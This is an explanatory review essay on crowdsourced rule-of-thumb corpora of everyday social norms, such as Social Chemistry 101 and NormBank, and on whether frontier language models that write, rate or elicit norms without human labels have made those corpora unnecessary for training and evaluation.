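# Whether crowdsourced rule-of-thumb corpora still matter for frontier language models

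## What rule-of-thumb corpora are and what they were built for

Rule-of-thumb corpora are large collections of everyday social norms, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". Between 2020 and 2023, researchers paid online crowdworkers to write or label hundreds of thousands of these norms. They wanted to give language models some grasp of the unspoken rules people use to judge one another's conduct.

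Frontier models, the most capable general language models available, now write such rules on request. Given a sentence about punching a friend who stole from you and asked which norms are at stake, a model immediately produces a plausible list. *Follow the Norm* (2026) relies on this ability in one of its prompts, which has a model turn an existing rule of thumb into its opposite, as a cynical Reddit user might put it. Another study, *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), states its finding in its title. These abilities raise the question of what a paid-for collection of norms is still useful for. Few have addressed it directly, so readers mostly have to infer researchers' positions from what they built or measured. That takes some knowledge of what the corpora contain.

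### Social Chemistry 101

*SOCIAL CHEMISTRY 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the format and defined a rule of thumb as a "descriptive cultural norm structured as the judgment of an action". In the blender example, the action is running a blender at 5am and the judgment is that doing so is rude. A descriptive norm reports what some people approve of or expect, without settling what anyone ought to do. Forbes and colleagues wanted to gather judgments case by case instead of starting from ethical principles.

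Social Chemistry 101 started with 104,000 situations, which are one-sentence descriptions of events that workers wrote rules about. About 32,000 were titles of posts on the Reddit forum r/confessions, and 30,000 came from r/amitheasshole, where people ask strangers to judge who behaved badly. Another 30,000 were sentences from ROCStories, a collection of very short stories about ordinary life, and the last 12,000 were headlines from the Dear Abby advice column. The Reddit titles lean towards quarrels and guilty secrets ("banning my ex from my Spotify account"), while the ROCStories sentences are milder. Workers saw only the one line, so the rules don't take into account anything the poster went on to explain.

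For each situation, a worker wrote one to five rules, as if explaining good and bad behavior to a five-year-old. The instructions were fairly strict, which explains much of how the corpus reads. Every rule had to judge an action. For a situation about telling a husband not to buy his dream boat, "It's mean to squash someone's dreams" was acceptable, but "Boats are expensive" was not, because it doesn't judge an action. A rule also had to make sense to someone who hadn't seen the situation, which excluded "It makes them feel bad."

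Workers had to write rules general enough to cover other cases but specific enough to remain relevant to the original situation. If someone did not tip a cashier last Tuesday, "Not tipping a cashier last Tuesday is rude" would be too specific, and "It's rude to be cheap" would be so general that it could mislead. The preferred rule was "It's usually OK not to tip cashiers in retail or grocery stores". Forbes and colleagues conceded that compliance with this requirement was the hardest to assess, since it comes down to taste. Workers also had to avoid writing the same idea twice, including in reverse, as in "shirking chores is irresponsible" and "doing chores is responsible". They produced 292,000 rules averaging ten words, of which about 260,000 are unique.

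One of the paper's own examples shows what a set of rules for a single situation looks like. The situation is "Punching a friend who stole from me", and it has four rules:

- It is unacceptable to injure a person.
- People should not steal from others.
- It is bad to betray a friend.
- It is OK to want to take revenge.

The rules about injury and revenge concern the narrator, and the rules about theft and betrayal concern the friend. Calling the theft a betrayal is already an interpretation, since it treats stealing from a friend as worse than, or at least different from, stealing from a stranger. One rule condemns the punch, while another excuses the desire for revenge behind it. The two are in tension but strictly compatible, because wanting revenge is different from taking it. The corpus includes no ranking of the four rules and no verdict on whether the narrator was in the wrong. Forbes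 and colleagues intended this, because they thought moral dilemmas arise from conflicting rules and wanted to keep the conflict visible.

In a further round, workers labeled the rules for 12 attributes. They identified the action and which person in the situation the rule addresses. They recorded whether the action is legal where they live, how much cultural pressure they feel for or against it, and which "moral foundations" it involves (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, from a theory in social psychology). They also estimated what share of people would agree, in five bands from under 1% to over 90%.

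In the judgment label, workers had to record what the rule itself expresses, even if they thought it wrong, and they used the agreement label for their doubts. "Murdering people is great", an example from the instructions, would therefore get a favorable judgment and an agreement of under 1%. This lets the corpus include fringe opinions without presenting them as common, provided that users read both labels. The corpus contains 365,000 of these breakdowns, including several for some rules, which add up to more than 4.5 million labels and short texts.

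Forbes and colleagues limited their claims to the norms of English-speaking cultures in North America. They gave kissing someone on the cheek as a greeting as an example of something for which norms differ elsewhere. The 137 workers were mostly white, and nearly all had lived in the United States for ten years or more.

### NormBank

Asking people to write rules that apply beyond the case at hand strips out detail, and that detail often determines whether something breaks an everyday norm. *NORMBANK* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of drinking coffee. A customer can drink coffee in a cafe without breaking a norm, but a barista who drinks it while working there breaks one, as does a child who drinks it in a classroom.

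Logicians call this kind of reasoning non-monotonic because a new fact can overturn a conclusion that the earlier facts supported. A model also can't judge a situation just by judging each fact separately and adding up the results. Ziems and colleagues noted that it is typically okay to drink soda while working, and okay for a waiter to drink soda, but not okay for a waiter to drink soda while working.

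NormBank therefore reversed the procedure of Social Chemistry 101, in which workers received an event and wrote the norm. Its workers received a behavior and a setting, and wrote the conditions under which the behavior would be *expected*, *okay* or *unexpected*. They chose the conditions from menus or typed their own, and joined them with "and" and "or". For instance, spitting at a dentist's office is unexpected if the person is the dentist or a patient checking in. The menus follow a scheme borrowed from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who in 1959 described social life as a performance with settings, roles and scripts. NormBank contains 155,000 norms covering 70,000 distinct situations, with an average of between two and three conditions per norm. An entry looks more like a row in a database than a sentence somebody might say, so NormBank is a rule-of-thumb corpus only in a loose sense.

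Its three labels are also broader than they first appear. "Expected" covers both what duty requires and what will very probably happen, and "unexpected" covers both the forbidden and the merely improbable. One entry records that growing tomatoes in a garden is unexpected when the temperature is freezing and there is no greenhouse, which is true but hardly a norm in the way that a rule against rudeness is. Ziems and colleagues chose the language of expectation to avoid verdicts about what people ought to do. As a result, readers cannot tell from a label alone whether a behavior is wrong or just odd.

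GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, wrote part of NormBank, a 2023 corpus of human norms. Ziems and colleagues had it list five or six roles for each setting by completing phrases such as "Some roles at a casino:". They generated behaviors in a similar way, with prompts that began "Some things you would do" or, to get past the obvious, "Some things you would never do". This produced about 777 behaviors per setting, which filtering cut to about 113. Crowdworkers, paid a median of $30 an hour, then supplied the conditions. The researchers used people for that step because they wanted unusual cases and expected a model's suggestions to cluster around typical ones.

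### Corpora that reuse the format

Three other collections come up often in the debate, and all of them draw on Social Chemistry 101.

For *Moral Stories* (2020), Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues gave crowdworkers norms from Social Chemistry 101 and had them write 12,000 stories of seven sentences each. Each story states the norm, a situation and a character's goal, then shows one way to reach the goal that respects the norm and one that breaks it, along with the consequence of each. In one story, James wants to tire out his border collie. He either walks her on a leash for an hour or lets her run free, in which case she jumps on a passer-by who threatens to call animal control.

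*The MORAL INTEGRITY CORPUS* (2022) applied the format to chatbot replies instead of stories. Ziems, Yu and colleagues put questions from Reddit to three chatbots of the time and had workers write 99,000 distinct rules of thumb about the replies in 38,000 exchanges. When a chatbot claimed to smoke marijuana illegally to relax, the rules included both "Breaking the law is wrong" and "It's okay to try recreational drugs". Each rule was labeled for whether the reply agreed with it.

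The largest of these corpora is the Commonsense Norm Bank, with 1.7 million judgments. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, assembled it to train Delphi, a model that responds to a described action with a verdict such as "it's rude". The entries derive from existing datasets, about 1.5 million from Social Chemistry 101 and the rest from Moral Stories and two others. The researchers used rules to generate additional entries from this material. For example, they flipped "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" and paired the flipped version with the answer "no, it is kind". They also combined actions with different amounts of context and rephrased statements as questions. These corpora therefore share much of their evidence about human norms, because it comes from the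 same crowdworkers.

### Why the models of 2020 needed them

A language model is first pre-trained to continue text drawn largely from the internet. In 2020, a model with only this training could write fluent English about friends and theft, but it would not reliably do what a user asked. Zero-shot prompting, which gives the model an instruction or an opening phrase but no worked examples, often produced rambling text. Few-shot prompting, which includes a handful of examples in the prompt, helped the larger models. The standard remedy was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a chosen dataset, in this case several hundred thousand pairs of situations and rules.

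Forbes and colleagues framed the task as learning *p(r, b | s)*, the probability of a rule *r* and its attributes *b* given a situation *s*. In a harder version, *p(r | s, b)*, they fixed the attributes in advance and the model had to write a matching rule, such as one about loyalty that most people would accept. They fine-tuned several models on both versions, including GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model.

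Forbes and colleagues scored the models' outputs against references, or gold answers, which are norms or labels written by humans. One of their measures, BLEU, counts the short runs of words that an output shares with the reference, on a scale that tops out at 100. GPT-2 XL scored 0.46 without fine-tuning and 6.53 with it. Both scores are low, though even good rules can score low on BLEU, because one situation can prompt many of them and the workers wrote only some. Human judges did not rate the untuned model, because its outputs "predictably do not resemble RoTs" (rules of thumb).

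In the same paper, the researchers also trained a copy of GPT-2 XL on the corpus alone, without pre-training. It reached a BLEU score of 4.39, most of the way to the full model's. But when people rated from 1 to 3 how well its rules fitted the situation, it averaged 1.37, barely above the 1.25 for rules picked at random, while the pre-trained and fine-tuned version averaged 2.53. The corpus could apparently teach a model what a rule of thumb looks like, but matching rules to situations seems to have depended heavily on pre-training on ordinary text. This reading is uncertain, because a model without pre-training has also had little chance to learn English. If it is right, the corpora supplied form more than knowledge even in 2020, and later models learned to pick up that form from a plain instruction.

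On examples held out from the Commonsense Norm Bank, Delphi matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time, while GPT-3, with no examples in its prompt, matched them 60.2% of the time. Jiang and colleagues concluded that models need explicit teaching from "moral textbooks". But GPT-3 rose to 82.8% when its prompt contained worked examples, which suggests that a good part of its trouble was not knowing what sort of answer the test required. Delphi had trained on the same sources and in the same answer format as the test.

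### Three uses now in dispute

Researchers built these corpora for more than one purpose. Ziems and colleagues wrote that NormBank should "ground, train, and test" systems that reason about norms, and Forbes and colleagues hoped their corpus would be useful for studying ethics as well as for teaching models. Three uses have emerged, and the case for some has held up better than the case for others.

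The first use is as training data, which is what most of the money was spent on. Whether people still have to write the rules is an open question. *C-VARC* (2025), a corpus of Chinese value rules, has guidelines that closely follow those of Social Chemistry 101, including the warning against rules that only rephrase the scenario with a judgment attached, but a language model extracts the rules. The researchers tried three models on 100 scenarios and chose the one whose output human raters agreed with most.

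Norms written by people can also serve as references for evaluating models. For the Moral Integrity Corpus, three workers wrote a rule for each exchange, and a model's rule received the best of its three scores against them, so that it would not be penalized merely for a difference in style. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) uses the labels instead of the rules. It asks ten models, including GPT-4o, much the same question that the Social Chemistry workers answered, about what share of people would agree with a given rule, and compares their answers with people's. A model that writes rules fluently may still misjudge how many people hold them, so this use does not automatically end when the first one does.

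Finally, a corpus is a record of norms. It is a fixed set of statements that particular people wrote at a particular time, and anyone with access can search and count them. Forbes and colleagues searched theirs for words beginning with "smok" and found 451 rules. A small random sample included "It's bad to smoke", "You should not smoke inside" and "It's okay to ask someone not to smoke in your car".

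## The view that frontier models have made the corpora unnecessary

One view is that a fixed corpus adds nothing if a frontier model can write norms for any situation, at almost no cost, that people rate as highly as crowdworkers' own. Social Chemistry 101 covers 104,000 situations, but someone with a problem of their own is unlikely to find it there, while a model can write rules for whatever situation they describe. On this view, the corpora are like printed logarithm tables after the arrival of the pocket calculator, which were mostly correct and had been expensive to compile, but which people no longer had a reason to use.

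The argument does not imply that building the corpora was a mistake. Social Chemistry 101 has been public for years, and current models may have learned partly from it. If so, someone who thinks the corpora are unnecessary can accept that they were useful for training these models and still hold that they are no longer needed.

Hardly anyone argues outright that frontier models have made corpora of norms unnecessary. The closest stated argument is about commonsense knowledge. *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (West, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2021) proposed a new role for people, as "small-scale evaluators to train critic models rather than authors of commonsense knowledge". Two members of the team, Jena Hwang and Yejin Choi, had worked on Social Chemistry 101 a year earlier.

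Much depends on what it means for a model's norms to be comparable to people's. Comparable acceptability means that people who look at rules one at a time find the model's no worse. Comparable accuracy means that the model is at least as accurate as people are about what people approve of. Comparable variety means that a thousand generated rules are as varied as a thousand human ones. A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. If it answered every situation with "It is good to be kind", it would hardly ever write an unacceptable rule, but a collection of its output would be worthless because every rule would be the same.

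### Acceptability

West and colleagues worked with ATOMIC, a crowdsourced collection of everyday causes and effects. A typical entry records that someone who argues with another person will want to avoid that person afterwards. They showed GPT-3 a handful of human-written entries at a time and had it continue the pattern. GPT-3 wrote about 6.5 million entries for roughly $6,000, or about a tenth of a cent each. They estimated that the comparable part of the human collection, about 600,000 entries, had cost around $40,000, or about six cents each.

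Crowdworkers accepted 78.5% of a sample of GPT-3's unfiltered entries, compared with 86.8% of the human ones. West and colleagues then collected human judgments on 10,000 generated entries and trained a small classifier to discard the bad ones. Dropping about a fifth of the entries raised acceptance to 88.4%. The strictest filter left 2.5 million entries, four times as many as people had written, and raters accepted 96.4% of them. A copy of GPT-2 XL trained on this filtered set also generated better inferences than one trained on the human collection, with 87.5% accepted compared with 81.5%.

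This was a striking result for 2021, but it covered causes and effects rather than norms, and West and colleagues left other kinds of knowledge to future work. Two years later, in the NormBank paper, Ziems and colleagues directly compared model-generated norms with human-written ones. They gave each model a setting, a behavior and a label, and asked it for the conditions that make the label true. For example, smoking a cigar in a limousine is "okay" if the smoker is an adult, nobody else minds smoke and the limousine's rules allow it.

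They prompted two versions of GPT-3, davinci-002 and the newer davinci-003, with seven entries from NormBank as examples. They also fine-tuned three smaller models on NormBank itself, of which BART, with about 400 million parameters, did best overall. People then rated output for 300 pairs of setting and behavior per model, along with human entries from the corpus. They gave four ratings:

- *Correct*: the conditions really do make the label true.
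- *Sensible*: all the conditions can hold at the same time.
- *Normative*: the share of individual conditions that help express a human rule or expectation.
- *Relevant*: the share of individual conditions that bear on the norm without redundancy.

| | Correct | Sensible | Normative | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 davinci-003 | 61.1% | 95.0% | 91.8% | 87.8% |
| GPT-3 davinci-002 | 49.0% | 87.3% | 90.5% | 83.5% |
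| BART (best setting for each rating) | 46.0% | 100.0% | 94.3% | 97.0% |
| Human entries | 55.0% | 82.5% | 72.9% | 81.7% |

The newer GPT-3 beat the human entries on all four ratings. Its lead on correctness is less certain than it looks, because with 300 items in each group, the margin of error on such a difference is about eight points. Its 19-point lead on the normative rating is much less likely to be due to chance.

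The comparison also favored the model, because NormBank's workers were supposed to think of unusual cases, and raters more readily endorse conventional conditions than unusual ones. Some human entries marked "incorrect" may have been right, since some raters lacked the background to judge them. Still, a 2022 model that had seen only seven NormBank entries did at least as well as the workers. Its predecessor had scored 12 points lower on correctness, so anyone extrapolating from the two versions would have expected later models to do much better than the human entries.

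Ziems and colleagues drew a more cautious conclusion. They mainly compared GPT-3 with BART and found that GPT-3's answers were often correct but more "prototypical". Its conditions also matched less of the human entries, scoring 51.7 on the overlap measure ROUGE-L against BART's 77.1. For example, GPT-3's only explanation for why someone would be expected to leave a backyard gate open was that the person was the homeowner. BART's answer added that the homeowner might be working outside, which explains the open gate.

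GPT-3 also made some bad errors. In one example, it output a norm that drinking milk on an athletic field is unexpected for anyone who is not the coach and is not there to "hydrate" in warm weather. BART's version was that it is unexpected for athletes who are playing sports. Ziems and colleagues concluded that prompting "may not fully replace" fine-tuned generation and suggested combining the two.

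That reply gives the corpus a continuing role, since BART had learned the task from it. But it is a weak defense on correctness, where BART trailed the newer GPT-3 by 15 points. It mostly supports the idea that training on human entries made a model's answers fuller and less conventional. The experiment could not rule out that a better model with a better prompt would supply the missing detail.

Caleb Ziems, who led the NormBank project, was also lead author of *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2024), which tested 13 models zero-shot on 25 benchmarks. Twenty of these asked for labels or other structured answers, and five asked for free text. For the free-text tasks, two of the researchers ranked model outputs and crowdworkers' references without knowing which was which, and a model beat the reference only if both preferred its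 output. The best model for each task won between 38.9% and 68.2% of the time. Because these rates fall on both sides of 50%, they fairly support both the abstract's description of model explanations as often better than the crowdworkers' references and the results section's conclusion that "no model substantially outperforms human annotation".

None of the five tasks required models to write norms. The models summarized what had made someone feel an emotion, explained figures of speech, described the intent behind misleading headlines, stated the prejudice implied by a hateful post, and reframed gloomy thoughts positively. The benchmark closest to everyday norms was a labeling task, in which models judged whether one Wikipedia contributor's request to another was polite. GPT-4 did best of the zero-shot models, scoring 59.7 out of 100, but a much smaller model fine-tuned on human labels scored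 75.8, so human data still helped on that task. The study is good evidence that crowdworkers' free text is not hard to match, but it provides little evidence about rules of thumb.

Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, came closer to testing the argument. They took the plots of 80 films from Wikipedia, 20 each from the United States, China, India and Iran, and had 88 people with ties to those countries write rules about the films in the format of Social Chemistry 101. GPT-4o wrote five rules for each plot from a few-shot prompt, and another five when told to answer as someone from the film's country. Five raters from a separate group of 56 people scored each rule from 1 to 5 for how accurately it represented a social norm.

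GPT-4o's rules averaged at least 3.8 for every country. They tied with the human rules for India and Iran, scored 0.1 points higher for the United States and scored 0.2 points lower for China. The difference for China was statistically significant. It is unclear whether the difference for the United States was, because the paper describes it as not significant but reports a p-value of .003. Telling the model which country to speak for made no significant difference.

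Raters also found GPT-4o's rules less specific to the culture than the human ones. Liu and colleagues suspected this partly explained the accuracy scores, since people everywhere can agree with a generic norm. The same problem affects any test that rates rules one at a time. Forbes and colleagues asked their workers to balance vagueness against specificity, and a rating for accuracy alone does not measure that balance.

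Even this comparison used newly written human rules rather than the 2020 corpus, and the writers worked from film plots, not single sentences. No one appears to have published a blind test in which people rate a 2025 or 2026 frontier model's zero-shot rules against Social Chemistry 101's for the same situations. The common claim that models match crowdworkers therefore rests on older models and related tasks.

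The view is probably right about acceptability anyway. GPT-3 roughly matched human entries in 2023, GPT-4o roughly matched human rules in 2025, and their successors are unlikely to do worse.

*NormGym* (2026) includes newer models but sets them a different problem, in which they must infer a norm by interacting with others and then put it into words. In one published example, Claude Opus 5 correctly identified the main rule of a queue, that it bends left, but added two rules the norm did not contain, about the exit route and areas to keep out of. A model that states familiar norms well can still state false ones fluently when it has to infer them from what people do.

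### Accuracy about what people think

The evidence on accuracy involves more recent models and favors them more strongly. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* used data from 555 Americans who rated, from 0 to 9, how appropriate a behavior is in a given situation. The 555 scenarios paired each of 37 behaviors, such as laughing, flirting or reading, with each of 15 situations, such as a job interview or a bus. Each scenario received about 40 ratings. The researchers then asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating for every scenario.

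GPT-4.5's estimates differed from the group average by a mean of 0.68 points, less than any of the 555 participants' own ratings did. When the researchers rounded the estimates to whole numbers, like the participants' ratings, GPT-4.5 still beat 553 participants. With the same rounding, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 beat 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 beat 96.0%.

However, the models predicted the average rating, while the participants rated how appropriate they found the behavior themselves. A participant who saw nothing wrong with singing on a bus, but knew that most people would, counted as inaccurate. The researchers defended the comparison by arguing that people who judge appropriateness are mostly reporting what they perceive to be a shared standard, but acknowledged that future work could ask people to predict the average too. Without that comparison, the study does not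 show that models understand public opinion better than people do.

The finding is still useful to someone deciding whether to pay for human labels. A model is probably a better guide than one American to what Americans on average consider appropriate, and most rules in Social Chemistry 101 have labels from only one worker.

The models also tended to make the same mistakes. People rated reading in church 6.43 on average, presumably because they thought of hymns and scripture, while GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also rated it too low, but GPT-5 rated it too high. All four models overestimated how acceptable it is to kiss at the movies and underestimated how acceptable it is to mumble there. Across all scenarios, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60.

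Some errors were specific to one model. GPT-4.5 was 4.7 points too low on waving to a friend in one's own room, while none of the three later models was off by much more than a point. But many of the models' errors were correlated, which weakens the case for replacing a crowd with models. Averaging the answers of 40 crowdworkers lets their individual quirks cancel out, whereas averaging the answers of several models removes less of the error.

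Models had more trouble with Social Chemistry 101's agreement question, which asks how many people agree with a rule. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* tested them on 400 rules, each rated by 50 workers. On the five-point scale, most models missed the workers' most common answer by between half a point and a full point on average. GPT-4o's average error ranged from 0.76 to 1.12 points, depending on the prompt and where the rule came from. One point is the difference between saying that half of people agree with a rule and saying that 75% to 90% do.

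This is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. The workers were guessing about other people, so a model could be right about public opinion and still not match their answers. The workers also agreed with one another no more than chance would predict. They answered in 2019 and 2020, and the models in 2024, so some of the gap may reflect changes in opinion. However, the models' answers were closest to those of workers under 40, which is a reason to ask whose opinions a model describes accurately.

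### Variety

*Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026) examined both acceptability and variety using the same stories, and the models did well on one and badly on the other. Wu and Piper took summaries of 14 novels, each from a country with a different main language, and translated every summary into all 14 languages. For each of the 196 resulting texts, three people who spoke the language and lived in a matching region each wrote the moral of the story, producing 588 morals. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and five smaller models also wrote morals and were told to answer as a native speaker from the relevant country.

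Wu and Piper then showed readers pairs of morals and asked which better captured a lesson of the story. They collected more than 2,100 choices, some between two human morals and some between a human moral and one by GPT-4o. Readers consistently preferred GPT-4o's morals, even to those written by people from their own region and in their own language. On acceptability, this result strongly supports the view.

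But GPT-4o tended to draw similar morals from a story whichever country it was supposed to represent. Wu and Piper scored how close in meaning two morals for the same story were, with 1 meaning identical. Morals that people wrote in different languages averaged about 0.42, Gemini's 0.57 and GPT-4o's 0.68.

For the Dutch novel, 12 of GPT-4o's 14 morals mentioned justice. People who read the same summary wrote "Even an old hand can make a mistake" and "Sometimes not knowing is a remedy". Widely shared values, such as security and benevolence, were also more common in the models' morals, while power, achievement and pleasure were less common. This finding is tentative because Wu and Piper used models to label the values.

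Wu and Piper discarded and replaced about 12% of the human morals because they looked too much like a model's, and they suspected that some participants had used AI despite instructions not to. Discarding these morals could have exaggerated the contrast between human and model morals, but the main similarity results held when the researchers put them back. The suspected AI use also gives the view some support, because someone who pays a crowd to write norms today may receive a model's norms anyway.

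Morals of stories are not quite rules of thumb. A rule of thumb must judge an action, and some morals, such as GPT-4o's "Justice ultimately prevails", don't. Differences between languages are also only one kind of variety, and it is a separate question whether generated rules about everyday situations are as narrow as the morals.

If they are, how much it matters depends on the use. It matters little for a chatbot that needs one sensible rule for a given situation. But a model that gives nearly the same answer on behalf of everyone is a poor substitute for the corpora when a researcher wants to know which rules different people would come up with.

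## The view that the corpora are still useful for training

The main argument for still training on the corpora is that a model that writes an acceptable rule on request can still judge badly when it has to apply one, and further training on human judgments might help. Jiang and colleagues made this argument explicitly in their paper on Delphi. Other researchers mostly imply it by continuing to train models on the corpora.

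### Delphi and NormBank

Delphi is the strongest evidence for this view from the years when the corpora were new. Jiang and colleagues took an 11-billion-parameter model already trained on commonsense questions and trained it further on the Commonsense Norm Bank. Delphi agreed with crowdworkers 92.8% of the time, more often than GPT-3 or GPT-4. GPT-4, a far more capable model in general, reached 79.5% with no examples in its prompt.

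But GPT-4's score is probably a poor guide to what it had learned about norms, because the older GPT-3 scored higher once its prompt included examples.

Delphi also learned most of the task from very few examples. It reached 86.9% accuracy with 0.1% of the training data, or at most about 1,700 examples, and 93.2% with all of the data in the same experiment. The other 99.9% added only about six points, although that nearly halved the error rate.

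Some of what Delphi learned carried over to other tasks. Jiang and colleagues gave Delphi and two earlier models in its line, which had not been trained on the Norm Bank, 100 examples each of hate speech detection. Delphi beat the better of the earlier models by 4.05% on one benchmark and 5.81% on another. These gains are more convincing than the headline score, because practice with the Norm Bank's answer format could hardly have helped Delphi detect hate speech.

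The evidence from NormBank is more mixed. Ziems and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small model from 2019, to label NormBank's norms as expected, okay or unexpected. They then trained it on other tasks to see whether the NormBank training had helped. On Dilemmas, in which a model chooses between two actions on moral grounds, accuracy rose from 64.3% without NormBank to 71.1% with it. On Anecdotes, in which a model decides who is in the wrong in a real-life story, accuracy rose only from 68.3% to 68.7%.

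Nearly all of the gain on Dilemmas was available from general training on social situations, without NormBank's norms. In the same experiment, Ziems and colleagues also tried first training RoBERTa on SocialIQa, a set of multiple-choice questions about people's motives and reactions, and it then scored 70.9% on Dilemmas.

RoBERTa could not follow written instructions, so training was the only practical way to get moral judgments out of it. Current models have learned from far more text and have been trained further on instructions and human preferences, which leaves less for a corpus to add. Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment on a frontier model.

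### Getting judgments out of a model without human labels

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) tested whether models need the labels. They suspected that pre-training already gives a model most everyday moral judgments, and that the difficulty is getting it to express them consistently.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called Internal Coherence Maximization. The model labels a set of examples so that the labels fit together, then trains on its own labels. In the moral version, a typical example is the claim "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", which the model must mark true or false.

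The method gives any set of labeled examples *D* a score:

*U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)*

*P(D)* measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. To calculate it, researchers hide one label at a time, show the model the other examples with their labels, and record the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. *P(D)* is the sum of these logarithms over the whole set. It is high when the labels follow a pattern the model recognizes, such as "true" for everything that is polite.

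Marking every claim "true" would also make the labels easy to predict. *I(D)* discourages shortcuts like this by counting contradictions, such as labels that rank A above B and also B above A. The constant *α* sets how much predictability matters relative to contradictions.

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the method searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and repair any contradictions among them.
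2. Pick another example, which may already have a label, and give it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the rest.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try the consistent combinations for that pair and keep the one that scores best.
4. Keep the change if it raises *U*. If it lowers *U* by an amount *d*, keep it anyway with probability *e*^(−*d*/*T*).
5. Lower *T* gradually and repeat from step 2.

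While *T* is high, the search accepts some changes for the worse, which can get it out of a bad start. As *T* falls, it accepts fewer of them. Once the search ends, the researchers fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

Alizadeh and colleagues applied this method to four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using 2,024 true-or-false items from the Commonsense Norm Bank. With only pre-training and no examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B scored barely above chance and the 70-billion-parameter version scored about 75%. The Llama chat versions scored roughly eight points higher. For every model, the unsupervised labels matched the human labels at least 81% of the time, more often than the chat versions' answers did, even with many human-labeled examples in the prompt. After training on their own labels, three of the four models slightly outscored versions fine-tuned on human labels.

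Human labels did better on ETHICS, a benchmark of short moral scenarios grouped by ethical theory, where fine-tuning on them beat the raw unsupervised labels. However, fine-tuning on the unsupervised labels closed the gap on most tasks. The unsupervised method did best on commonsense morality, where Mistral 7B rose from 67% to 96%. It rose only from 49% to 60% on utilitarian comparisons, where the task is to pick the more pleasant of two outcomes. Commonsense morality is the category closest to rules of thumb, so human labels were least needed for the kind of judgment that the corpora supply.

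This is a serious argument against paying for a couple of thousand labels of ordinary judgments, but a weaker one against using a corpus of 1.7 million. The models fine-tuned on human labels learned from at most about 2,000 Norm Bank items, and Delphi's results suggest that many more would have helped. The researchers also started from different models for the two methods, training chat models on the human labels and models with only pre-training on the unsupervised labels.

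In a larger experiment, Alizadeh and colleagues trained a reward model, which scores a chatbot's replies to guide its further training, on about 199,000 examples. They used the method to label 4,000 of the examples, trained a first reward model on those, and used it to label the rest. The final reward model agreed with human judgments 71.3% to 75.4% of the time, slightly less often than one trained on human labels.

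Even so, the chatbot trained with the unsupervised reward model won 71.7% of comparisons against the one trained with human labels. The two findings are hard to reconcile, and the win rate may reflect something other than better moral judgment. Alizadeh and colleagues described this as fine-tuning a frontier chatbot, but they built the reward model on Mistral, which was well behind the frontier.

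The Norm Bank and ETHICS had been public for years, so the models may have seen some of the human labels during pre-training, in which case the method partly recovered those labels rather than doing without them. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) found that methods of this kind are often overconfident on normative questions. These methods also tend to rely on prominent features of a text that are unrelated to whether it is true. Earlier evaluations used unusually tidy datasets, which may have made the methods look better than they are.

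Explicit teaching still seems to work better on one test. Jiang and colleagues wrote 8,094 statements about whether people of various identities have various human rights, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi got 1.3% of them wrong. In Alizadeh and colleagues' study, the four models got 4.1% wrong on average with unsupervised labels, and about 10% as ordinary chatbots. When Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi further on judgments about questions it had answered badly in a public demonstration, its error rate fell to 0.7%. Labels that target a model's known mistakes may therefore be more useful than additional ordinary labels.

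### Norms or answer formats

These experiments also bear on whether labels teach a model norms or only show it what sort of answer to give. Wen and colleagues found that without any starting labels, the model had too little context to understand the task and did little better than chance. Eight random labels were enough to start the search. Random labels carry no information about right and wrong, so they can only have shown the model that the task was to read a claim and answer "true" or "false".

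However, format cannot fully explain the result. The chat models could presumably already give true-or-false answers, and many human-labeled examples hardly improved their scores, yet the models still scored lower than the unsupervised labels. Making a whole set of judgments fit together also seems to have helped.

Human labels are necessary when they express a preference that the model would not expect. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. Their method, which uses no human labels, did no better than chance, because mentioning the sun is not part of the usual idea of a good poem.

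The same should be true of norms that are particular to a family, a workplace or a small community. Many of the rules in Social Chemistry 101 are much more widely shared, and a model trained on much of the internet does not need a crowdworker's label to learn that people should not steal. If labels are most useful where a norm is hardest to predict, the unusual entries in the corpora are probably the most useful for training.

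### Recent training on the corpora

Researchers still train on the corpora. In *A Unified Moral-Value Dataset for Instruction Tuning*, Zeng and Mai (2026) merged Social Chemistry 101 with ETHICS and UniMoral, a dataset about moral decisions in several languages. They converted the result into 421,662 samples for instruction tuning, which is training on pairs of instructions and good responses.

The three sources use different moral categories, so Zeng and Mai trained a small classifier to fill in the labels each source lacked. When rating how a scenario bears on a moral foundation, on a five-point scale, the classifier picked the right rating only 54% of the time, though it was rarely off by more than one point.

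They then trained Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, on mixtures of this dataset and a general one, and tested whether the actions it chose were consistent with its stated values. The score was 0.8485 with no moral data and peaked at 0.8521 when moral data made up 10% of the mixture. With more than 40% moral data, the score was lower than with none. The model trained on moral data alone could not produce answers in the required format.

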